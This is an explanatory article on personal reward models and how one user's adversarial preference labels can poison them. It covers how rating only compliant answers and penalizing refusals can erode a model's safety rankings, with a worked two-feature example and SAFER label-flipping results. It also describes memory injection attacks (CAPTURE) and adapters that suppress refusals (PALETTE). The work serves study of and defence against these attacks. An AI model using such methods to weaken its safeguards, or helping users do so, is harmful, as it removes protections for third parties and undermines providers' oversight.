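# Adversarial preference labels from a single user and the personal reward model

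## How ratings become a reward model, and how one is fitted to a single person

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives each of a chatbot's answers a numerical score, which developers use to shape what the chatbot writes. They train it on preference labels, which are people's judgements that one answer is better than another, or a thumbs up or down on a single answer. Developers usually pool many people's labels into one shared reward model. In a personal reward model, one person's labels set some or all of the parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), so that an assistant can suit that person's taste.

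A dishonest rater can exploit the same arrangement. Someone might reward every answer that complies with a request and penalize every refusal or warning, hoping that the assistant will stop favouring safe answers. An adversarial label is one given to push the model in a direction that its provider does not permit. How much effect such labels can have depends first on how a rating becomes a score, how a score changes an answer, and which parameters one person's ratings can change.

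### From one comparison to a score

Suppose a person asks an assistant how to descale a kettle, sees a short answer and a long one, and picks the short one. The training record then holds the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but nothing about why the person chose as they did.

To get from such choices to scores, researchers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that the person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

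P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, because only the difference enters the formula. Training then looks for parameters that make the recorded choices probable. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write the loss for one label, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

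loss = log(1 + exp(r(x, rejected) − r(x, preferred)))

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made. The total loss is the sum over all labels.

Suppose the reward model currently gives the short answer a score of 1.5 and the long answer 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that the person prefers the short answer with a probability of about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person does prefer it and 1.31 if they pick the long answer. The size of the gradient on the score difference equals the probability the model had assigned to the opposite choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A label that contradicts the model therefore changes the difference more than one that agrees with it, here by a factor of about 2.7. If the person picks the long answer and one training step reduces the difference by 0.73,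 it falls from 1 to 0.27, and the predicted preference for the short answer drops from 73% to about 57%. A real reward model computes its scores from shared parameters, so the same step also changes the scores of other answers to other prompts.

### From the score to the answers

Learning from feedback has two steps. Developers first fit the reward model, then train the policy, the language model that writes the answers, to produce answers with higher scores. The whole procedure is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains a base model on examples of good answers. It then gives the model prompts, rates the answers with several reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated answers more likely. The signals include correctness,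 helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

A policy that chases the score without restraint can end up writing strange text that the reward model happens to rate highly. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for departing from the reference model, which is the policy as it stood before the adaptation:

objective = average reward − β × (divergence of the policy from the reference model)

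The divergence is normally the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how differently two models distribute probability over possible answers. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began, and the reward dominates as β shrinks.

Three training methods are common. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples answers from the policy, scores them with the reward model and shifts the policy towards the higher-scoring ones in updates of limited size. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference model. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on single answers marked good or bad, so it can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of comparisons between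 pairs.

Some systems leave the policy's parameters unchanged and apply the reward only when a person asks something. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Other methods steer the text while the policy is generating it. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, chose such methods so that one language model could serve many people with different rewards, without retraining a copy for each person.

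### Where one person's labels enter

A reward model trained on pooled labels can fail users whose preferences conflict. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, give the example of one user who prefers a formal answer to a prompt and another who prefers a casual one. A shared reward model averages their labels, scores both answers about equally and satisfies neither user. Researchers have tried several ways to avoid this, which differ considerably in how much of the reward they fit to the individual.

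The most direct design trains a separate reward model on each person's labels, so the labels can change every parameter. A version that takes less compute attaches an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to a common model and trains only the adapter. The common parameters stay fixed, but the adapter's output feeds into the score, so the labels can still change how the model rates almost any kind of answer. Shenfeld and colleagues put the usual requirement for a reward model at thousands of labels, far more than one user will give. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Adapts to Any* that training such parameters from scratch on a handful of labels leads to overfitting, in which the model reproduces the few choices it was trained on and predicts new ones badly.

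Much of the recent work gives the individual far less to move. It learns a small set of basis reward functions from many people and mixes them differently for each person:

r(x, y) = w · R(x, y) = w₁R₁(x, y) + w₂R₂(x, y) + …

R(x, y) is the list of scores that the basis reward functions give to an answer, and w is the list of the user's weights, one per function. Bose and colleagues took the idea from recommender systems, which fill in a large, mostly empty table of users and items by assuming that a few underlying patterns explain most of the entries. For a language model, the items are all possible pairs of prompt and answer, which are far too many to list, so Bose and colleagues train a neural network to compute the basis scores.

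In an example with two basis functions, the first happens to track brevity and the second detail. (Learned functions have no names, so a developer has to work out what each one measures.) The short answer about the kettle gets basis scores of 2 and 0.5, and the long one gets 1 and 2. For a person with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the short answer has a reward of 1.25 and the long one 1.5, so the long answer ranks higher. A few labels in favour of short answers might shift the weights to 0.8 and 0.2. The basis scores stay the same, but the rewards become 1.7 and 1.2, so the short answer now ranks higher. Because the weights do not depend on the prompt, the shift favours brevity in every conversation, including those on subjects the person never rated.

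For a new user, Bose and colleagues freeze the basis reward functions and minimize the Bradley-Terry loss over w alone. Shenfeld and colleagues use a similar method with a penalty on large weights, and they choose each question to reduce the remaining uncertainty about w as much as possible; 10 to 20 questions are enough in their tests. Cai and colleagues train a shared set of starting weights, then adjust them for each new user with a few gradient steps. In all of these systems, a new user's labels can change only how the functions are mixed, not what they measure. Restrictions on the weights, such as requiring them to be non-negative and sum to one, further narrow the range of mixtures.

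People whose labels went into the original training can affect other users, because those labels helped to fit the basis reward functions that everyone shares. Bose and colleagues average each training user's loss before summing across users, so a person who rates a thousand pairs has no more influence on these functions than a person who rates ten. Cai and colleagues give more weight to users whose preferences the model predicts poorly, in order to protect people with unusual tastes. This also means that an unusual rater in the training group can influence the shared functions more than a typical one.

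The remaining design computes a code from the person's past labels, without training anything on that person. The code is a short list of numbers that describes the person's preferences, and the reward model takes it as an extra input when scoring new answers. The best-known example is variational preference learning (VPL), from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024). *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) adapts the method to general preference data and describes the steps. A language model converts each answer in a labelled pair into a list of numbers. A second network, the encoder, then combines the pairs and their labels and outputs a mean and a variance for the code.

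One person's labels therefore change only the code and leave every parameter of both networks as it was. The reward model can still respond to the code in any way it learned during training, and a different code can reorder answers across all subjects at once. The original experiments leave some doubt about how the method behaves with real raters, because the preference data were synthetic and, for one dataset, new users had to answer questions from a fixed survey.

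Lee and colleagues combine an inferred code with basis reward functions. Their encoder turns each label into an estimate of the person's preferences and a confidence level, merges the estimates so that those with higher confidence count for more, and derives the user weights from the result. This takes a single pass through the network and no training on the new user.

### What products do with ratings

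All of the systems above are research systems. Shenfeld and colleagues came closest to ordinary use. They fitted rewards to real people and used them to steer the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and participants preferred the personalized answers to the default ones 67% of the time. Predicting individual taste is still hard. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on pairs of answers that were similar in general quality but differed in how well they met one user's stated criteria. The highest accuracy in any subject area was 75.94%, from a general-purpose model that saw no information about the user. The models that the team had fine-tuned for personalization scored between about 49% and 68%, where guessing would give 50%. The benchmark puts these personalized models at a disadvantage, because it has only one query per user and they normally learn from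 several.

In their published documentation, OpenAI and Anthropic describe ratings of their commercial language assistants as data for shared models, and neither company describes a reward model for each user. Such models could still exist, because help pages explain what a company may do with data but give little detail about how its systems work. These pages also don't show what other providers do.

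OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that when a user gives a thumbs up or down, it may use the entire conversation to train "our models", even if the user has otherwise opted out of training. For a version of GPT-4o released on April 25, 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal to the training based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company's early assessment was that several changes, including the new signal, had together weakened the primary reward signal that had kept such behaviour in check. Everyone who used that version got the same model, whatever ratings they had given. ChatGPT does adapt to individuals through memory, which changes the policy's input but not the reward. OpenAI's *Your year with ChatGPT FAQs*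 describes memory as stored information that the assistant can use in later conversations.

Anthropic's stated practice would make it difficult to build a personal reward model from its feedback buttons, because fitting one person's weights requires knowing which ratings that person gave. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company removes the link between a rating and the user's ID before using the rating, does not combine it with the user's other conversations, and may use it to train its models.

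Some products outside the large assistants do learn from one person's ratings. Midjourney, an image generator, uses them to build personalization profiles. Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards* says that a profile starts to work at 40 ratings and is fairly stable by 200, and its *Using the Website* lists a profile that works with version 8.2 of the image model. The company has not said whether a profile is a reward model, a set of weights or a code. The companion chatbot Replika is closer to a language assistant. One of its help pages tells users that votes on individual messages help "your Replika" learn and improve over time, and another says that feedback also improves conversations for users as a whole. Replika does not say what it trains, so a user's votes might be adjusting a personal reward model, a stored profile or only the model that all users share.

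## When a person's own rating counts as an attack

A preference label records what a person chose but not why, so an adversarial label can look exactly like an ordinary one. A label is adversarial when the rater gives it to change what the model will do later and the provider does not permit that change for that person.

A label can be adversarial under this definition without being dishonest or malicious. Someone who rewards a forbidden answer may sincerely prefer it to a refusal, and the label is still adversarial. If the person doesn't care about the answer and rewards it only in the hope that the model will refuse less often in future, the label is also dishonest. Almost everyone who rates answers in a product that learns from ratings hopes to change the product, so the condition about purpose excludes little beyond slips and idle clicks. Whether a label is adversarial therefore depends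 mostly on the provider's rules, and a person who has never read those rules can still give adversarial labels.

### Neighbouring cases

Careless labels differ from adversarial ones in which comparisons they get wrong. Suppose a person prefers the short answer in 90% of comparisons but hits the wrong button one time in ten, whatever the answers contain. The short answer will then win 82% of the recorded comparisons (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The preference looks weaker than it is, but it would reverse only if the person hit the wrong button more than half the time. An adversarial rater chooses which answers to reward, so the labels all shift the reward model in the same direction.

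Labels from an honest person with unusual tastes also push the same way. In *Beyond a Global Norm*, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) estimated how sensitive individual people are to toxic language. They used PRISM, a dataset that links people to their ratings of chatbot answers, and averaged the toxicity scores of the answers each person had rated, giving more weight to those the person disliked. The profiles varied widely. Diaconescu and colleagues attribute such differences to identity, experience and social norms rather than noise, although they regard their profiles as only a proxy for what people feel. If a product allows profanity, a person who rates it highly because they like it more than most people do is not attacking the reward model.

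A paid annotator who sabotages a shared model harms people who never saw the labels, and an ordinary user can do the same. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one user with no special access could plant false facts and insecure coding habits in a model that learns from everyone's votes. The paper describes the threat as "malicious but protocol-compliant user feedback". That description also fits a person who misuses a personal reward model, but in that case the changed answers go to the person who cast the votes.

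Some people try to get past a model's refusal with a cleverly worded prompt. This changes the policy's input but not the reward, so the effect normally ends with the conversation. A successful adversarial label changes the reward model's scores, so a plainly worded request may get the forbidden answer weeks later. The two methods can be combined, because a person can only reward an answer the policy has produced, and a clever prompt can elicit that answer. Hillel and colleagues relied on the randomness of the model's output to obtain the answers they wanted, then voted for them.

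### Who is wronged

Poisoning normally involves an attacker and a separate victim. In a backdoor attack, for example, an adversary adds examples to someone else's training set in order to manipulate the trained model later. With a personal reward model, the rater supplies the data, uses the model and wants the result, so nobody has tampered with anything that belongs to the rater.

The clearest victims are people outside the conversation. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, describe a user who adapts a model to write misogynistic comments and posts them online. The women who read those comments have grounds for complaint, even if the model does exactly what its user wants. The provider has weaker grounds, because the user broke its terms of service. Other users are affected only if the labels also help to train something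 they share, such as the basis reward functions.

People disagree more about whether raters can wrong themselves. Cai and colleagues warn that a reward model trained only on one person's feedback may amplify that person's extremes, which could matter a great deal to someone who is ill or in distress. But Kirk and colleagues point out that John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows society to restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others, could support personalization that affects nobody else. Under that principle, an adult who wants blunter answers about their own risky hobby has a fair claim to them.

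### A nurse, a novelist and a forbidden request

A nurse asks about drug doses at work and marks down every answer that contains a caveat she does not need. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, divides model behaviour into what a system may freely personalize, what it may personalize with safeguards, and what it must keep the same for everyone. Adjusting an answer to the user's expertise falls in the first category, and safety-critical information falls in the third. The nurse's ratings could teach the model to omit both advice to consult a professional, which is of little use to her, and maximum daily doses, which protect her patients.

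Her labels are not adversarial if the provider lets clinicians go without the caveats. If the provider requires the caveats in every answer about doses, the same labels meet the definition, though few people would call her an attacker. This is a real drawback of relying on the provider's rules. The definition also misses honest labels that unintentionally make a model less safe. In systems that mix basis reward functions, her weights apply to every prompt, so her dislike of caveats at work could remove warnings from answers about electrical wiring, where she may well need them.

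The novelist rewards scenes of cruelty and marks down versions that soften them or add a moral. Sensitive content falls in Gârbacea's middle category, which calls for safeguards such as transparency and user control. Providers disagree about how much of it to allow, so the same ratings can be ordinary in one product and adversarial in another. If the novelist's ratings began to favour scenes containing working instructions for a weapon, they would be adversarial in any product that forbids such instructions, because a reader can follow the instructions even when a fictional character gives them.

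The third person rewards the model for complying with requests that the provider refuses for all users. These labels are adversarial whether the person is curious, wants to test the system or plans to hurt somebody. The motive affects how much blame the person deserves, but not what the labels are meant to do to the model. A tester the provider has hired to try the same thing is in a different position, because the provider has permitted it.

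### Is it poisoning at all?

There is a serious argument that the third person has not poisoned anything. A personal reward model is meant to predict what one person prefers, and that person's labels are the evidence of the preference. If the model then predicts the person's choices accurately, it has learned what it was supposed to.

The usual signs of poisoning are missing too. Researchers can compare a poisoned shared model with one trained on clean labels, but for a single user there may be no cleaner set of labels to compare with. The model would also look accurate when tested on new ratings from the same person. Diaconescu and colleagues likewise measure personalization against the person's own ratings, counting an answer as better aligned when its toxicity scores are closer to those of the answer the person rated highest. If that answer was abusive, a more abusive answer can count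 as an improvement.

The moral argument starts from the fact that pooled labels fail people with minority tastes. In Gârbacea's example, 60% of annotators prefer direct answers, so the model becomes direct and poorly serves the 40% who want careful caveats. Kirk and colleagues add that developers have often relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people following guidelines written by a handful of researchers. On this argument, that group's taste in caveats should not override the taste of the person who has to read them.

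This argument is good for the nurse and probably for the novelist, but weaker for a rater who votes strategically. Someone who rewards answers they do not care about, only to shift the weights, gives false evidence of their preferences, and the model learns something untrue about them. They may be delighted with the outcome, but their labels no longer express their preferences.

The main reply is that the argument misstates the target. The provider never set out to satisfy every preference the user might have, only those within certain bounds. The difference is easy to write down:

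- unbounded target: the answer y with the highest r(x, y) for this user
- bounded target: the answer y with the highest r(x, y) for this user, among the answers permitted for prompt x

Under the bounded target, a label that favours a forbidden answer may accurately report the user's taste, but it doesn't determine what the system should do. If the label moves the policy towards forbidden answers, the system has departed from its intended target, even though the reward model has fitted its data well.

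*Personalisation within bounds* (2023) turns this idea into three tiers of rules. The model provider must block responses that are very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content. The provider or the company that builds the application may then add its own restrictions, as well as requirements such as a compulsory dosage warning. The user's preferences apply within the space that is left. A lower tier cannot override a higher one, so a user cannot get advice on making bombs by personalizing a model whose provider has ruled it out. Kirk and colleagues later described the space left to the user as the overlap of technical feasibility, the law and the organization's policy.

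The advocate of personalization and the advocate of bounds would both refuse the third person, who is the hardest case. Gârbacea argues strongly for learning individual preferences, but also wants behaviour with external effects to stay the same whatever the user prefers. That would rule out harmful content and misinformation while leaving style, tone and emphasis to the user.

People can still disagree about where the bounds belong and who should set them. *Personalisation within bounds* does not settle which principles should determine a restriction's tier, and it expects enforcement to be imperfect. It also assumes that providers will act in good faith or that regulators will make them. If a provider's rules are needlessly broad, reasonable users can be classed as adversarial raters. The bounded view is still the better basis for deciding what the system should do, because the unbounded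 view gives no weight to the people whom the answers might hurt. But "poisoning" in this setting means a breach of the provider's rules, and the model may still have learned its user's preferences correctly.

### Permission that does not depend on ratings

Some people have a good reason to ask for help that a provider refuses to the public. *PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a sample of Nipah virus, which could be dangerous from a layperson and routine from a vaccine researcher developing a diagnostic test. In their design, the provider checks the researcher's credentials and then loads a small adapter that reduces refusals in one subject area. The adapters stay on the provider's servers, and users can send requests but cannot alter the model.

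Tan and colleagues first look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with refusal. They then train an adapter to suppress this pattern for the authorized subject and reproduce the model's normal activity for everything else. Each subject has its own adapter, and the provider can add several together for a person who needs more than one. In one test, they gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B expert-level questions on chemistry, biology and cybersecurity from the WMDP benchmark. With the chemistry adapter on, the refusal rate fell from 96.4% to 7.2% for chemistry questions but barely changed for cybersecurity questions and general harmful requests.

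Other results showed less separation between subjects. The chemistry adapter also reduced refusals in biology from 93.3% to 75.2%, and the cybersecurity adapter reduced refusals of general harmful requests from 99.3% to 85.2%. A provider that means to relax only one rule can therefore relax others, even if it includes examples of what to keep refusing.

Either an authorized adapter or adversarial labels could make a model answer more chemistry questions, but the provider has given permission only for the adapter. The nurse could benefit from a similar arrangement, since the provider would learn much more from checking her registration than from a hundred thumbs-down ratings on caveats. However, Tan and colleagues assume that someone has already done the check, and they describe authorization itself as an open question.

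### What labels alone cannot reveal

Ratings are a poor substitute for credentials for a simple logical reason. A learning algorithm is a procedure that takes data and returns a model. Call the procedure A, the honest person's labels D₁ and the adversary's labels D₂. If A sees nothing but the labels, then

D₁ = D₂ implies A(D₁) = A(D₂)

An adversary who marks down exactly the caveats that the nurse marks down will receive the same model as she does or, if the procedure involves chance, will have the same probability of receiving each possible model. Improving the procedure does not change this. A provider that withholds the model from the adversary must also withhold it from the nurse.

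Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) similarly showed, in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, that without some assumption about the structure of the data, planted backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features. Many defences look for the planted examples as outliers, but a personal reward model may have no honest labels to compare them with, because the adversary may have supplied every label. Comparing the user with other users would flag the novelist as readily as someone with bad intentions.

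The argument is about intentions, so a provider can still act on content. If one of the answers in a labelled pair is forbidden to everyone, the provider can disregard the label, whoever gave it. Labels that an honest person might also have given are harder to deal with.

Honest and adversarial labels will usually overlap only in part, and *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) proves a bound for this kind of situation. The paper studies assistants that keep a written memory of the user, not reward models, and its attacker is an outsider who slips false preferences into that memory. Suppose an assistant has noted that its user likes detailed technical explanations, and six weeks later a request appears for short summaries without code. The user may have moved into management, or may want brevity only in certain meetings. The request might also be sarcasm, or an attacker might have hidden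 it in a document the assistant retrieved.

The bound applies to any rule that looks only at how recently something confirmed the old preference and which channel the new claim came through:

(share of false claims accepted) + (share of genuine claims rejected) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ measures how much the rule's inputs differ between genuine and false claims when the attacker imitates genuine ones as closely as possible. It ranges from 0, when the inputs are distributed identically, to 1, when they never overlap. The same inequality holds for a rule that uses only ratings, because it follows from a general result about distinguishing two probability distributions. If δ is 0.3, a rule that accepts 20% of adversarial labels must reject at least 50% of honest ones.

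CAPTURE tries to do better by using more of the history. A small language model turns each message or document into a proposed preference. A second component then decides whether to keep the old preference, add the new one, limit it to one context, replace the old one, hold the claim in quarantine or ask the user. Lasting values, preferences tied to a context and passing goals sit in separate layers, which fade at different speeds. Hossain and colleagues tested the system on 480 held-out synthetic conversations from 96 simulated users, with these results:

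| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Genuine changes followed | Sarcasm, typos and weak hints stored as preferences | Success of attacks adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory that favours recent claims | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% | not tested |
| Filter that accepts only the user's own messages | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% | 22.1% |
| Standard neural network trained on the same data | 15.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% | 27.9% |
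| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% | 24.7% |

CAPTURE followed more genuine changes than the filter and let through fewer attacks, but its security advantage disappeared once the attacker adapted to it, since the filter's 22.1% is not reliably different from CAPTURE's 24.7%. When an attacker planted a claim in a document and the user later pasted the passage into the chat, the attack succeeded 43.6% of the time against the filter and 17.5% against CAPTURE. The conversations came from the team's own generator, but attacks written independently by twelve outside testers gave a similar ranking, with 18.3% succeeding against CAPTURE.

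Much of this design would not help against an adversarial rater. CAPTURE tries to establish whether a preference really came from the user, which is true of an adversarial rater's labels. Asking the user works when the user is honest, but a person who wants the model to stop refusing will confirm the preference. The fixed limit on an answer's estimated risk, which nothing in the memory can raise, would still help. Hossain and colleagues keep this limit outside the personalization because safety is "not a preference the user may revise". When they removed it, attacks on safety succeeded about three times as often, while the share of genuine preference changes that the assistant followed rose by 4 percentage points.

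## What a reward model learns from labels that favour compliance

Suppose a provider has set no such limit, and a person's labels alone decide how a personal reward model scores refusals. A refusal and a full answer to the same question differ in length, tone, helpfulness and sometimes danger. Because the label doesn't include the reason for the choice, training spreads the credit over all these differences, and the label's effect depends on how much credit each one gets.

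The mathematics is simple if the score is a weighted sum of features, where a feature is any property of an answer that the model can measure. One training step on one label changes the weight of each feature by

change in weight = step size × (1 − p) × (feature in the preferred answer − feature in the rejected answer)

Here p is the probability that the model had given to the person's choice. The update raises or lowers the weight of each feature that differs between the two answers, whether or not the person cared about it, and leaves the other weights unchanged. If someone keeps choosing answers that are both shorter and free of warnings, their labels can't show which of these features they wanted, so both weights change.

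A reward model's scores do not always match the labels it was trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained partly on 160,800 pairs labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. On 26% of those pairs, the model gave the higher score to the answer the human had rejected. *SEAL* attributes part of this to ambiguous pairs. A few labels that conflict with a strong pattern may therefore have little effect on a shared reward model, but in a personal reward model, the adversary's labels may form the main pattern the model learns.

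### Three kinds of label

A person who wants fewer refusals can give three kinds of label. One is the needless-refusal label, which ranks an answer above a refusal when the request was harmless, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The two responses differ in whether they refuse and how much they help, but neither contains anything dangerous.

Developers also want reward models to penalise needless refusals. In 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues warned in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that a model trained to refuse some requests might start to refuse innocuous ones. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a training method in which half of the reward on harmless prompts comes from a general reward model and half from a language model that scores refusals low, and lowest when they also scold the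 user. Labels that penalise needless refusals are therefore adversarial only when the user gives them to weaken refusals of something forbidden.

A caveat label marks an answer without a warning as better than a similar answer with one. Both answers comply, and the difference may be a useless apology or a necessary precaution. One scoring guide for automated judges, in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), counts relevant disclaimers as appropriate and excessive apologies as a minor fault. A label that records only "shorter, no warning" does not distinguish between them, which was the problem with the nurse's ratings.

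A forbidden-request label marks compliance as better than refusal on a request that the provider refuses for everyone. The preferred answer does not refuse and contains harmful content, so each label counts in favour of both.

Many people give labels that favour compliance without planning an attack. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 participants to rate chatbot answers while imagining either a benign or a malicious reason for the question. Participants liked full compliance best in both cases. Movva and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found that users of LMArena, a site where people compare answers from different models, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content.

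### An example with two features

A simple example is a reward model with only two features. "Refuses" is 1 if the response is a refusal and 0 otherwise, and "harmful content" is 1 if the response contains any and 0 otherwise. The model starts with a weight of −0.5 on refusing and −3 on harmful content, which produces the rankings the provider would want. On a harmless request, an answer scores 0 and a refusal −0.5, so the answer ranks higher. On a forbidden request, compliance scores −3 and a refusal −0.5, so the refusal ranks higher.

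A needless-refusal label lowers the weight on refusing and leaves the weight on harmful content alone, because neither answer contained any. A forbidden-request label lowers the weight on refusing and raises the weight on harmful content by the same amount. With a step size of 1, the scores develop as follows:

| Labels given | Weight on "refuses" | Weight on "harmful content" | Harmless request: answer / refusal | Forbidden request: compliance / refusal |
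|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −3 | 0 / −0.5 | −3 / −0.5 |
| 20 needless-refusal labels | −3.01 | −3 | 0 / −3.01 | −3 / −3.01 |
| 2 forbidden-request labels | −2.08 | −1.42 | 0 / −2.08 | −1.42 / −2.08 |

After twenty needless-refusal labels, compliance with a forbidden request narrowly outscores a refusal, although no label concerned a forbidden request. The single "refuses" feature serves every topic, so a lesson about frozen computer programs lowers the score of refusing to help with a weapon. Two forbidden-request labels have a larger effect, because they contradict the model's predictions and move both weights. (The counts depend on the step size and say nothing about how many labels a real system would need.)

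A separate score for harm protects the second ranking, and a larger penalty protects it better. The first needless-refusal label changes the weight by 0.38 and the twentieth by 0.05, because the model learns to predict these labels. If the weight on harmful content were −10 instead of −3, the ranking would reverse only after about 22,000 of them. With a penalty that large, labels on harmless requests barely affect how the model scores responses to forbidden ones. They have no effect if the model has separate features for refusing harmless and forbidden requests, because the feature for forbidden requests never appears in the labelled pairs.

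Caveat labels change neither weight in this example, because both answers comply and neither is harmful. In a real model, the feature that detects refusals might also respond weakly to warnings. If a warning counted as 0.3 of a refusal, a caveat label would also change the score of refusing, but more slowly.

In a personal reward model made of basis reward functions, the user weights take the place of the two weights above, and the functions take the place of the features. If one of the functions scores refusals in general, the user's labels against needless refusals will reduce its weight in every conversation. The developers trained the functions on earlier labels from other people, and those labels determined whether the functions distinguish refusing a harmless request from refusing a dangerous one.

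### How real reward models score refusals

The most direct evidence of spread comes from labels that ordinary users skewed unintentionally. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a shared reward model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A language model read each user's next message and judged how satisfied the user was with the previous answer, producing about 186,000 labels. Some users had complained when the chatbot correctly refused a sensitive request. Peng and colleagues found about 572 of these complaints and corrected their labels, then trained a second version of the model without the correction.

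The 572 labels were 0.3% of the data. Without the correction, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on test pairs where a refusal should score higher, and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on pairs where a helpful answer to an ordinary request should score higher. Accuracy on chat, mathematics and code changed by no more than one percentage point. A model that always gave refusals the lower score would get 0% on the first test and 100% on the second, and the uncorrected model's scores moved most of the way toward those values.

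This is roughly what the two-feature example predicts when one refusal feature applies to all topics. The complaints concerned sensitive requests, yet the model also came to score refusals of ordinary requests much lower. A person who gives only needless-refusal labels would be relying on the opposite generalization, from harmless requests to sensitive ones. In the example, a single weight produces both. A real reward model might have learned something about harmful content that prevents the generalization this person needs, and Peng and colleagues did not test for that.

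Accuracy on the refusal pairs is also unstable. Leaving out some 12,000 positive labels inferred from the flow of the conversations lowered it to 68.3%, even with the complaints corrected. All of these numbers come from one model with 4 billion parameters.

Other work suggests that many reward models score harm separately from refusal. Revel and colleagues had a language model label each text for 19 features, then estimated how many points each feature added to the reward score when the others stayed constant. Before training on the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, a harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a comparable harmful one. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The ability to refuse earned additional points. This regression describes the scores on one dataset and cannot show that the model computes harm and refusal separately inside.

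Zheng and colleagues tested whether the score of a refusal depends on the request. They had five widely used reward models, and GPT-4o acting as a judge, evaluate five types of response to the same questions, from flat refusal to full compliance. They also varied the user's stated motive. For questions that looked harmless, most of the models ranked compliance highest when the motive was benign and refusal highest when it was malicious. A model that gave refusals low scores whatever the request could not produce these rankings.

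The second set consisted of 440 questions that looked harmful on the surface. Two of the reward models ranked full compliance first on these questions whatever the motive, while the others ranked it lower. Because reward models differ in how they treat refusals, the same adversarial labels might reverse the ranking quickly in one model and hardly change it in another, so a provider would have to test its own model.

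### SAFER and the labels that matter most

Shi, Xie and colleagues (*SAFER*, 2026) looked for features related to safety inside reward models. They trained two reward models on about 102,000 labelled pairs, starting from versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often interpret these features but can rarely interpret the raw activity.

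The dictionary held 16,384 features. Shi and colleagues looked for those that were much more active in preferred answers than in rejected ones, or the reverse. They had GPT-4o rate how closely each of these related to safety, and kept 32. They used the 32 features to score each labelled pair by how strongly it trained the model to prefer the safe answer. To simulate an attack, they reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, retrained the reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers.

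They compared this selection with two others. One reversed pairs at random, and the other chose pairs by the gap between the reward model's own scores for the two answers. The table gives the safety score first and the chat score second:

| Model and selection | 0.5% reversed | 1% | 2.5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, random | 93.2 / 91.9 | 91.9 / 89.9 | 92.0 / 88.3 | 92.8 / 84.1 |
| 1B, by reward gap | 89.9 / 88.8 | 86.1 / 79.6 | 82.0 / 63.7 | 77.7 / 57.5 |
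| 1B, SAFER | 83.1 / 89.1 | 79.7 / 89.1 | 78.1 / 87.7 | 71.8 / 91.3 |
| 3B, random | 94.7 / 90.2 | 94.5 / 91.9 | 93.9 / 89.1 | 93.9 / 84.6 |
| 3B, by reward gap | 93.2 / 86.6 | 93.0 / 81.6 | 87.8 / 69.3 | 81.1 / 54.5 |
| 3B, SAFER | 86.9 / 90.8 | 84.2 / 91.1 | 82.2 / 90.8 | 75.1 / 90.5 |

With no labels reversed, the smaller model scored 92.3 for safety and 89.4 for chat, and the larger one scored 94.9 and 89.1. Reversing 5% of the labels at random lowered the larger model's safety score by one point. Reversing the same number of labels chosen by SAFER lowered it by almost 20 points and slightly raised the chat score. Choosing the labels by reward gap lowered both scores, which suggests that this method picked out pairs with a large difference in general quality.

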